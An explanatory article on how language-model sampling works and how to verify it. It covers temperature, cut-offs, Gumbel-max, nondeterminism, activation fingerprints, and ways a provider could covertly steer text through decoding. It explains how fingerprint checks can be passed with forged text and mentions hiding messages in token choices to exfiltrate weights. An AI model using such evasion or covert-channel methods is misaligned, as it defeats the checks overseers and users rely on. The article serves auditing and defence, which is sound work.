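# Verifying sampling parameters and randomness in language model outputs

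## How a token is chosen, and why checking the model does not check the choice

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software then picks one. This second step, called sampling, decides which words the reader sees, though its core is only a few dozen lines of code in a typical open-source system, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Verifying the sampling step means establishing, once a response exists, that whoever ran the model picked its tokens using the declared procedure and random numbers that nobody had rigged.

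The provider runs the model on its own machines, and the client sends a prompt and gets a response. The verifier, who may be the client, an outside auditor or the provider's own quality team, checks the response afterwards. The provider knows nearly everything about how it produced the response, while the client sees only the text and perhaps a few probabilities. Much of the work on closing this gap addresses the worry that the provider secretly runs a cheaper model than it advertises. Researchers now have good checks for that, but those checks verify almost nothing about the sampling step, because of how that step works.

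### From text to scores to probabilities

The first stage is the forward pass. The model takes all the text so far and computes one number per vocabulary token. These raw scores are the logits, which can be positive or negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum, so that every result is positive and they add up to 1. Temperature, written T, enters here as a number by which the software first divides every logit:

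pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. As *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, notes, sampling becomes greedy as T approaches 0, and the distribution approaches uniform as T grows without limit. In between, the effect is easiest to see with numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The formula gives these probabilities:

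| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The model and its logits are the same in all three rows, but the fourth token appears about a hundred times as often at temperature 2 as at 0.5.

Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case and always takes the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving models, uses greedy decoding whenever the temperature is below 0.00001.

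Most systems also discard the least likely tokens before they draw one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits top-k to Fan and colleagues in 2018 and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues in 2020. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

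In the middle row of the table, top-k with k = 3 drops the fourth token. Top-p with p = 0.8 keeps only the first two, since 0.637 + 0.202 = 0.839, and rescales them to 0.76 and 0.24. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.064, which again removes only the fourth. The order of the steps also matters, so two systems with the same settings can keep different sets of tokens. vLLM applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. At temperature 2, a top-p of 0.8 keeps three tokens in vLLM, but would keep two in software that applied top-p before temperature.

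Clients usually send these settings along with the prompt, if the provider lets them. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) needed temperature 0 for its measurements and found that 33 of the 205 models in its catalogue gave it no control over temperature. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family, 27 models, reject the parameter. Five Anthropic models, from Opus 4.7 onward, either reject it or silently ignore it, and one Google model also accepts but ignores it. A further 25 models take no seed. Models that silently ignore the temperature setting are the most troublesome for a verifier, because a request with temperature 0 returns no error even though the setting had no effect.

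### Two ways to draw one token

Once the probabilities are ready, the software gets random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program that expands a starting value, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed, with the same sequence of draws, gives the same stream. All the intended randomness in a response can therefore come from one short value, which is why the sampling step can be checked.

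There are two common ways to turn the stream into a token. The older and simpler one is the inverse probability transform:

1. Put the tokens in a fixed order and compute the running total of their probabilities.
2. Draw one number u, uniform between 0 and 1, from the seeded generator.
3. Return the first token whose running total exceeds u.

Suppose the tokens a, b, c and d have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1. If the random number u is 0.62, the sampler chooses b, because u lies between a's total of 0.5 and b's total of 0.8. The width of that interval is b's probability, so over many draws b is chosen about three times in ten.

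The other method is the Gumbel-max trick, which draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary:

1. For each token i, draw a number gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution. In practice the software draws a uniform u and computes −ln(−ln u).
2. Add T · gᵢ to the token's logit.
3. Return the token with the largest sum.

This gives the right probabilities, as the case T = 1 shows. Logits differ from the logarithms of the probabilities only by a constant common to all tokens, so the chosen token has the largest ln pᵢ + gᵢ. A Gumbel number is −ln q, where q is drawn from the exponential distribution, so the chosen token has the largest pᵢ / qᵢ and therefore the smallest qᵢ / pᵢ. The value qᵢ / pᵢ is distributed like the time until an alarm clock rings, if it rings at random at an average rate of pᵢ. Among independent clocks like this, clock i rings first with probability exactly pᵢ.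 An older version of vLLM's sampler uses the pᵢ / qᵢ form, dividing each probability by exponential noise and picking the token with the largest result.

The same four tokens have log probabilities of −0.69, −1.20, −1.90 and −3.00. If the noise is 0.2, 0.9, −0.4 and 1.1, the sums are −0.49, −0.30, −2.30 and −1.90. Token b has the largest sum, so it is chosen again, only 0.19 ahead of token a.

Over many draws, the two methods choose tokens with the same frequencies. On any single draw they usually disagree, even with the same seed, because the first uses one random number per position and the second uses one for every vocabulary entry at each position. Replaying a response therefore requires knowing which method produced it, and the name of the inference engine is not always enough to determine that.

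Karvonen and colleagues report that most modern engines, including vLLM, use Gumbel-max because it is faster on graphics processors (GPUs). In vLLM's current code, this holds for requests that have their own seed. Requests without a seed that set top-k or top-p on an Nvidia GPU normally go to a separate library, FlashInfer, which uses rejection sampling. This method draws candidates and discards those that fail the cut-off. vLLM's developers guarantee only that FlashInfer's outputs are "statistically equivalent" to those of the ordinary path. To remove a bias on CPUs, they have since changed how vLLM generates noise from the seed there, so the same seed can give different text before and after the upgrade. SGLang, a rival engine, added a seeded sampler in 2025 that generates its Gumbel noise with a hash function.

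Karvonen and colleagues cite Hugging Face's Transformers library as an example of the inverse transform, which is worth confirming before anyone builds a check on it. Transformers draws tokens with the multinomial function of PyTorch, its underlying software framework. That function uses a separate fast path for a single sample, according to the PyTorch change note *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial*, so the method can vary with the version and the device. llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on personal computers, draws tokens with a component of the C++ standard library (the call is in *llama sampler*). The C++ standard does not prescribe an algorithm for that component, though the usual implementations search running totals.

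### Why the same seed can still give different text

Given fixed logits and a fixed seed, either sampler returns the same token every time. But the logits can vary, because a forward pass consists largely of long sums, and rounding to a limited precision makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

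He thinks the main cause is variation in batch size, rather than the earlier explanation that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add things up in an unpredictable order. Given exactly the same set of requests, the forward pass of a typical server returns bit-for-bit the same numbers each time. But a server processes many clients' requests together in batches. The batch size changes with the load, and the GPU routines (kernels) split their sums differently for different batch sizes. A single client therefore cannot reproduce its own result, because that result also depends on other clients' traffic, which the client cannot see.

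Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. He used temperature 0, so there was no sampling randomness. He got 80 different outputs, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Tiny numerical differences could cause this split because the top two candidates were close, and the split affected the rest of the text because each token depends on the ones before it.

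Batch-invariant kernels remove this cause by splitting each sum the same way whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the kernels are slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds under vLLM's defaults took 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 after some tuning. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent in SGLang. SGLang's ordinary mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials of the same prompt, while its deterministic mode gave one in every test. The SGLang team still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility work. vLLM now offers the feature too, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta.

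Even with the kernels, the output still depends on the machine. vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees reproducible results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, even with every setting right. Changing the machine can have a large effect when the text is long. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under greedy decoding varied by up to 9 percent, depending on the number and type of GPUs and the batch size.

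A verifier seldom has the provider's exact combination of hardware and software, so its logits differ slightly from the provider's. These differences usually don't change which token is chosen. In the four-token example, u = 0.62 is far enough inside b's interval that rounding error won't change the result. But if u had been 0.79999, a tiny shift in the boundary at 0.8 could have changed the token from b to c. A verifier that requires an exact match will therefore sometimes accuse honest providers, while one that accepts near misses gives a dishonest provider a little room to manipulate the choice.

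### What a check of the model establishes

Work in this field repeatedly uses four cryptographic tools. A hash function maps data of any size to a short string, and nobody can in practice find two inputs that map to the same string. A commitment is a short published value, often a hash, that fixes hidden data so that its owner can't change the data later. A keyed pseudorandom function turns an input, such as a position in the text, into a number that looks random to anyone without the secret key, so one key can supply all the random numbers for a response. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

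In the simplest case, a provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. The provider then can't later claim that different weights were the advertised model. The commitment alone shows nothing about any particular response, since the provider could commit to one model and serve another.

Activation fingerprints tie the model to a particular text. A fingerprint is a short summary of the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the forward pass, and the provider sends it with the response. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial that takes 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding errors do the most damage to small ones. The verifier then runs the finished text through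 its own copy of the model, recomputes the values and accepts if the differences stay under preset thresholds. In the paper's experiments, this caught every changed model, prompt and numerical precision with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found the fixed thresholds not sensitive enough to minor deviations such as quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Their own scheme, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection that both sides derive from a shared seed, then measures the distance between the two results. It separated a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly after two tokens.

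These are strong results about the forward pass, but the verifier's computation starts from the finished text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can therefore write any text it likes, run the right model over it, record the fingerprint and get a perfect score. They say the fingerprint proves "reconstructability", as opposed to generation. It shows only that some forward pass of this model over this text yields these activations, and a provider can produce a valid fingerprint for any text, including one that a person typed by hand.

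A fingerprint is a function of the weights, the prompt and the response tokens. Temperature, top-p and the seed are not inputs, so two providers who arrive at the same tokens in different ways will send the same fingerprint, up to rounding. Sending every activation in full would not change this. A verifier who has recomputed the logits may notice that a response is extremely improbable under the model, but a provider who picks the most convenient of several plausible responses will easily pass this statistical check.

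Checking the model can also miss honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that systematically kept the most likely tokens from being picked. It went unnoticed for weeks, while users got Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts. A fingerprint of the resulting text would have matched, because the fault was in how tokens were chosen.

One advantage of zero-knowledge proofs is that the verifier doesn't need to see the weights. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), an accepted proof establishes that there exist weights that match the published commitment and make the declared architecture produce the output y from the input x. If the proof covers only the computation of the logits, the provider can still choose the text first and prove the logits for it afterwards. Gong and colleagues assume that when the provider samples at random,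 a public, committed seed fixes the whole sampling path. This would prevent the provider from choosing the text first, provided the proof also covers the sampling step, as it does in some newer proof systems. The guarantee then depends heavily on who chose the seed.

Forward-pass checks are still useful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the forward pass accounts for the vast majority of the computation, so a provider has the most to gain by cheating there. They argue that a provider who served a degraded model would still have to run the correct one to forge a fingerprint, and so would do the computation it was trying to avoid. This seems a bit too strong, because the same paper reports that one pass over a finished text has 3 to 5 times the throughput of writing it token by token. A provider could let a small model write the response and run the large one only for the single pass.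 The fingerprint would still match, since the verifier also uses a single pass. If the small model needed a tenth as much computation per token, the total would be between 30 and 43 percent of what an honest provider uses.

A provider can pass these checks and still influence what the text says by running the advertised weights at the advertised precision and intervening only after the logits are computed. To catch this, the verifier has to test the token choice itself, for instance by replaying the response with a shared seed, as Karvonen and colleagues do in their companion method, Token-DiFR.

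## What a provider can change through decoding alone

Decoding turns logits into text. Without changing the weights or the prompt, a provider can use sampling settings other than the declared ones, alter the scores of particular tokens, forbid tokens, end the response early, generate several responses and keep one, or pick the random numbers itself. Most of these add almost nothing to the provider's costs, but they differ a lot in how much they can change the text.

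### Temperature and cut-offs

Temperature changes the probability of each token but not the tokens' ranking, because it divides every logit by the same positive number. In a choice between two tokens, it raises the odds to the power 1/T. A token with a 68 percent chance at T = 1 has odds of 2.1 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent, and at T = 2 the token's chance falls to 59 percent. Greedy decoding always picks this token.

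In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) had an OpenAI model choose between Huggies at 30 cents and Pampers at 16 different prices, 1,000 times at each price. They then varied the temperature with Pampers at 31 cents. Below 1, the model chose Pampers, already the leader, more often than its own probabilities implied, while above 1 the shares evened out. They warn that temperature can bias the average answer as well as its spread. For example, if the probabilities of answers 1 to 4 on a survey scale are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average answer is 3, but greedy decoding always returns 4. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports the same shift in models that imitate survey respondents, and lowering the temperature made their answers match those of real people less well.

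Temperature also affects models' answers to political questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee et al., 2026) gave open models political personas, such as "Authoritarian-Right", and scored their replies to the Political Compass questionnaire. In the four largest models, the distance between personas shrank steadily as the temperature rose from 0 to 2. This distance measures how well a model keeps assigned roles apart, so the result doesn't show that a model's default politics change with temperature.

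Other studies found that temperature had little effect. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) regenerated complete samples with GPT, Gemini and Grok models at temperatures 0.2 and 1.0, and the averages and spreads stayed close to those at 0.5. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B ranked 15 countries on various traits at six temperatures from 0 to 1. On average, countries moved about half a place or less from their rank at temperature 1. These results are consistent with how temperature works. It preserves the order of the options at each token, and a ranking depends mostly on order. Lowering it also adds little to the probability of an option that already has a 95 percent chance. Temperature matters most for questions where the model gives several answers similar probabilities, and probably least for aggregate scores.

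Cut-offs go further than temperature because they reduce some token probabilities to exactly zero. Even a mild cut-off can affect many long responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as the company's typical top-p. If a cut-off removed a full 1 percent of the probability at every position, more than 99 in 100 responses of 500 tokens sampled without it would contain at least one token that it forbids. If it removed 0.1 percent, about 39 in 100 would.

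Neither change requires extra computation. A reader might notice a very high temperature, because odd words start to appear. But a response sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, or a top-p of 0.9 instead of 0.99, could easily have come from the declared settings.

### Adding to a score, or forbidding a token

A logit bias can change the ranking of tokens, which temperature can't. Adding a number b to one token's logit multiplies that token's term in the softmax formula by e^(b/T) and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the token's odds change by the same factor. At T = 1, a bias of 3 raises a token's probability from 5 percent to 51 percent, because it multiplies the odds by 20.1, from 0.0526 to 1.057.

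| Chance without bias | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 51.4% | 88.7% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.3% |

These figures are for T = 1. The same bias has a larger effect at lower temperatures. At T = 0.5, a bias of 3 multiplies a token's odds by 403, which raises a probability of 5 percent to 95.5 percent. Under greedy decoding, a bias on the second-ranked token changes the choice if it exceeds the gap between the top two logits.

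Biasing a single token can determine a whole recommendation. Sun and Zhang recorded the first token that revealed which brand the model had chosen, which came about six tokens into the response on average. When Pampers cost 34 cents, the model chose the two brands about equally often. If it gave Pampers a 50 percent chance at that token, a logit bias of 1 would have raised that to 73 percent. The rest of the response would then have followed naturally from the choice.

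Watermarking already gives providers a legitimate reason to build tools that shift token probabilities during decoding. A common kind of watermark, which *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) cites as a precedent, splits the vocabulary into preferred and non-preferred tokens and makes the preferred ones more likely to be sampled, so that software can later recognise the text. The same paper coins the term "Probability Placement" for undisclosed commercial influence inside an assistant that users take to be neutral. Advertising researchers have proposed open versions, in which advertisers bid to influence next-token probabilities. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) lets that influence change as the response unfolds. These market designs don't show that any provider secretly sells placement today.

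A token mask, the extreme case, sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so their probability becomes zero. If those tokens held a share m of the probability, rescaling multiplies the probability of every remaining token by 1/(1 − m). Banning a rival's name that had a 5 percent chance therefore raises the other probabilities by a factor of only about 1.05. But suppose a schema allows only "yes" and "no", and the model had put 90 percent on hedged openings such as "It depends", 6 percent on "yes" and 4 percent on "no". The mask raises "yes" to 60 percent and "no" to 40 percent, and the reader gets a plain "yes" or "no" with no sign that the model would probably have hedged.

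A mask reliably suppresses a word only if it blocks every way the model can tokenize that word. In Sun and Zhang's data, the model began the same brand name sometimes with the token "P" and sometimes with "Pamp", so banning only one would have left the other available. A bias or a mask takes the provider one addition per affected token. Someone reading a single response has almost no evidence of the change, because the model might have left the word out anyway.

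### Ending the response early

A response ends when the model emits a special end token or when the text reaches a length limit. Both are part of the sampling step, so a provider can shorten responses by lowering the limit or biasing the end token. The effect of a bias compounds with length. Suppose the end token has a 2 percent chance after each of 20 sentences. The response then continues past all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. Adding 2 to the end token's logit at T = 1 raises the chance of stopping after each sentence from 2 to 13 percent, and only 6 percent of responses continue past all 20.

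When a provider makes the model end its response early, the reader loses whatever would have come late, often caveats, exceptions and the lower items of a list. This is the only decoding change that saves the provider money, because the model generates fewer tokens. A provider that charges by the token has an incentive to do the opposite and suppress the end token to pad the response. Readers are much less likely to notice a response that stops after the third of five points than one that breaks off in the middle of a sentence, because models often write short answers.

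### Keeping one of several responses

A provider can also leave every setting alone, write n honest responses and send the one it likes best. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling. If a single response has some property with probability p, at least one of n has it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance in one response | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
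| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 59.0% | 97.2% | nearly 100% |

A provider that draws n samples and sends one of them can raise the probability of any output at most n-fold. It can only send a response it has drawn, and if the model produces that response with probability p, the chance of drawing it in n tries is at most np. This limits steering to log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two samples and 4 bits for sixteen. An output the model would write once in a million tries remains very unlikely at any practical n. But if one answer in five mentions a brand, a provider that draws sixteen samples has about a 97% chance of getting at least one that mentions it.

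The average amount of steering is lower than the limit. It can be measured by the KL divergence, which here is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection raised the probability of the response sent. Earlier work had used ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, or 2.65 bits for n = 16. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a provider who wants 1. Best-of-n gives a 1 with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The KL divergence cannot exceed one bit, because selection can at most double a probability of one half, yet the formula grows without limit as n increases.

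A provider that selects among honest responses gains more when those responses differ more. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) drew ten long answers per question at temperature 0.9 and compared the values that each answer argued for. The answers agreed more on everyday moral dilemmas than on broad questions about technology, crime or politics, so a provider has more to choose from on the broad questions. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed a Gemini model's answers to five versions of a question about gifts, each asked ten times. Each answer named about 12 brands, and the count typically varied by two to four brands between identical requests. These figures deserve some caution because Żatuchin works for a company that sells this kind of audit, and the paper's second version withdrew several results based on synthetic data. Some variation is expected, though, so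 a brand missing from a single answer is not evidence that the provider manipulated the answer.

Choosing the best of n responses takes n times the computation of generating one, which is a real deterrent at n = 64 and a small one at n = 2. But if the provider writes a response in ten blocks and keeps the better of two candidates for each block, the probability of any one output can rise by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024-fold, for only twice the computation. Reaching the same limit by choosing among complete responses would take 1,024 times the computation. The practical gain is smaller, presumably because unfinished text is harder to judge. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting by blocks generally reaches similar trade-offs with a tenth as many samples.

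Developers used these methods to get safer and more accurate answers. Beirami and colleagues trace controlled decoding, in which a second model steers the first one's token choices, to Yang and Klein in 2021, and Meta used best-of-n responses to train Llama 2 in 2023. Both methods work unchanged for goals the client wouldn't approve of. A reader who gets the winning response from best-of-n can't detect the selection, since each candidate is a true sample from the advertised model at the advertised settings.

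### Choosing the random numbers

When the blocks are single tokens, selection takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the logits once per position and the sampler can draw from them repeatedly without another forward pass. Instead of redrawing, a provider can also pick a random number that gives the token it wants.

In the earlier example with tokens a to d, d had a probability of 0.05. Under the inverse probability transform, any u from 0.95 up to 1 returns d, so a provider who wants d can use 0.97. Under Gumbel-max, the provider gives d enough noise to beat the other tokens. The leading sum was −0.30 and the log probability of d was −3.00, so any noise above 2.70 is enough, and an honest generator produces a value that large about 6.5 percent of the time. Neither the u nor the noise value looks suspicious, and the logits, temperature, cut-offs and masks are all as declared.

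A provider that controls the random numbers can choose any token in the support, the set of tokens with probability above zero. No n-fold limit applies, because the provider can make a 5 percent token certain at one position and do the same at the next. In *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), control of the random numbers produced exactly the chosen tokens in 538 of 540 trials on GPT-2, a small older model. Such control also lets a provider hide messages in its token choices, a threat that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses. If a single seed must supply every random number, the provider can't set them one by one and has to search for a convenient seed. How hard that search is depends on how the seed is made.

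Through decoding alone, a provider can produce only tokens in the support. Without cut-offs, the support includes the whole vocabulary in principle, because the softmax function never returns exactly zero. In practice, computers store random numbers with limited precision, so some very unlikely tokens can't be selected. This caused both failures that You and colleagues report, where the wanted token had a probability below one in ten million.

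When sampling uses a cut-off, what a provider can change depends on the order of operations. In the table for the four-token toy vocabulary, the last token has a 1.9 percent chance at temperature 1, and a top-p of 0.95 removes it. Adding a bias of 3 after the cut-off has no effect, because the cut-off has already set the token's logit to minus infinity. Adding the same bias before the cut-off raises the token's chance to 28 percent, so the token survives. A declared top-p therefore limits a dishonest provider only if the rule also specifies at which step a bias may be added, and someone checks that the provider complies.

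### When the change is an accident

Providers can also make such changes by mistake. Between August and early September 2025, three faults degraded responses from Anthropic's Claude models. One, unrelated to decoding, sent some requests to the wrong servers. The other two affected token generation. Karvonen and colleagues describe these two as a single bug, but Anthropic reports separate causes and symptoms.

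The first of these began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. This produced the Thai and Chinese characters, and also obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

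The other fault traces back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and parts at 32-bit, so they could produce different top tokens. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug in a fast, approximate version of top-k. For some batch sizes and model configurations, that operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

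Losing that token has the same effect as masking it. If the toy vocabulary lost its first token at temperature 1, the probabilities of the other three would rise to 0.556, 0.391 and 0.052, so a token that should appear one time in five would appear more than half the time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on September 4. It rolled back Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports consistent with the bug, and Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the problem there. It then switched to exact top-k and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

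Several things kept the faults hidden. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look like random noise. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

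Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that bugs alone caused the problems. Its account is detailed and plausible, but a client who had only the responses couldn't have confirmed it. A single response with a missing token looks the same whether a bug or a deliberate choice removed it, so evidence of intent has to come from patterns across many responses. Accidental changes tend to vary with technical conditions such as batch size, while deliberate ones would presumably vary with the topic, brand or type of client. These patterns aren't conclusive either, because a bug can favour somebody by chance and a careful provider can limit its interference to a few requests.

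### Does strong steering spoil the text?

Crude methods of heavy interference often make the writing worse, but not all heavy interference does, so readers won't necessarily catch the worst cases. A bias of 10 at T = 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 22,000, so a brand name with a one-in-a-million chance at an ordinary position would turn up roughly once every 46 tokens. Extreme temperatures also do damage. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that low temperatures made models give nearly the same answer every time to several survey questions, while raising the temperature to fix this brought more invalid replies. High temperature also doesn't reliably change an answer. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o strongly favored 7 when it had to choose a digit, and it still answered 7 about 40 percent of the time at the highest temperature tested.

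The claim fails for more selective methods. With best-of-n, each candidate is a normal response, so the provider can change the outcome a great deal without making the text awkward. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) puts the chance that the selected response scores higher than a fresh one on the selector's own measure at n/(n + 1), which is 94 percent for n = 16. Beirami and colleagues show that this is an upper bound, but they find very good trade-offs between the gain and the drift from the original model with n below 1,000. Anthropic's experience suggests the same for single tokens. If a model can usually recover from a token that makes no sense, it should easily continue from a plausible one that the provider chose.

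The damage seems to depend on how improbable the finished text is under the model, which can be quite different from how much the provider changed the outcome. Suppose a model would recommend a certain product in 30 percent of its answers, and the provider makes it recommend the product every time. The recommendation becomes more than three times as common, but this adds log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits, of improbability. Over a 300-token response, that is less than a hundredth of a bit per token.

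## Writing the sampling rule down so that it can be checked

A verifier can only test a token choice against a procedure that leads to exactly one token. "Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9" is not enough, because two engineers can implement it correctly and still get different text from the same logits and the same seed. The sampling rule has to settle every step between the logits and the finished response. For an engine that uses the inverse probability transform, a complete rule could read as follows:

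1. Start from the logits for position t, given the exact token IDs of the prompt, including any system prompt, and of the response so far.
2. Add the listed logit biases, then apply the listed penalties, counting only tokens of the response.
3. Set every token outside the token mask to minus infinity. Compute the mask from the client's schema with a named compiler at a named version.
4. If the temperature is 0, return the token with the highest logit. If several tie, return the one with the lowest ID.
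5. Otherwise, divide the logits by the temperature and apply the softmax function.
6. Sort the tokens by probability, with ties going to the lower ID. Keep them up to and including the one at which the running total first reaches p, and rescale.
7. Compute one random number between 0 and 1 from the seed and t, with a named generator.
8. Go through the remaining tokens in ID order and return the first whose running total exceeds the random number.
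9. Stop after a token on the stop list, or when the response reaches M tokens.

Other engines make different choices at almost every step, and most of those choices are equally legitimate, so the verifier has to know which ones the provider made.

### The order of operations

Applying the temperature before or after top-p can change which tokens survive. For example, suppose the tokens a, b, c and d have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, with T = 2 and top-p set to 0.75. If the software applies top-p first, a and b together reach 0.8, so it drops c and d. If it applies the temperature first, the probabilities flatten to 0.379, 0.294, 0.208 and 0.120. Then a and b reach only 0.673, so c stays in.

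| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut first, then temperature | 0.564 | 0.436 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature first, then cut | 0.431 | 0.334 | 0.236 | 0 |

With the same settings, c has no chance of being sampled if the cut comes before the temperature, and almost one chance in four if the temperature comes first. A verifier who cuts first would therefore accuse an honest provider who applied the temperature first and sampled c.

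Mistral AI's documentation page *Concept Deep Dive* warns that the order of samplers affects the final distribution. Karvonen and colleagues leave this order unclear. Their Gumbel-max pseudocode applies the cut-offs before the temperature, but their description of the inverse transform, in the same paper, applies the temperature first. The documentation of a small Go package on pkg.go.dev puts top-p first. llama.cpp lets users choose the order, while Ollama, another program for running models locally, does not, according to the personal blog post *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025).

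Pseudocode can also be wrong. Rinberg and colleagues explain correctly that Gumbel-max adds noise to the logarithms of the probabilities, but their pseudocode adds it to the probabilities themselves. Anyone who implemented that line literally would sample d about 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A published rule should therefore come with reference code and a few test cases that each give logits, a seed and the expected token.

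### Cut-off boundaries, ties and penalties

With a top-p of 0.75, b is the token that takes the running total past the threshold. The usual convention keeps b, but an engine that kept only tokens whose running total stays under 0.75 would keep only a. With a top-p of 0.8, the exact wording of the rule matters because a and b add up to exactly 0.8. A rule that adds tokens "until the total reaches p" keeps two, and one that adds them "until the total exceeds p" keeps three. Min-p has the same problem. A fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.05, which is exactly d's probability, so d is kept if the rule is "at least" and removed if it is "more than".

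The top two logits tie more often than one might expect. Many engines use the 16-bit format bf16, which can only represent numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so two close logits can easily round to the same value. The Go package breaks every tie in favor of the lower token ID, and according to its documentation, llama.cpp does the same.

Penalties discourage repetition based on the text so far. daslang's *dasLLAMA-03 — Sampling*, a tutorial for a small inference project, defines three. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has appeared in a recent window. A frequency penalty subtracts its amount once per appearance. A repetition penalty is a multiplier. If the first two are both 0.5 and a token has appeared three times, its logit falls by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which at T = 1 cuts a 50 percent chance to 12 percent. If the window is too short to include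 one of those appearances, the logit falls by only 1.5 and the chance is 18 percent. The rule must specify the window's length and whether the prompt counts. The tutorial's default is the last 64 generated tokens.

The rule must also state how the repetition multiplier applies to negative logits. Dividing a logit of 20 by 1.1 lowers it to 18.2 and cuts the token's odds by a factor of about six. Dividing a logit of −20 by 1.1 raises it to −18.2, which would reward the repetition, so implementations usually multiply negative logits instead.

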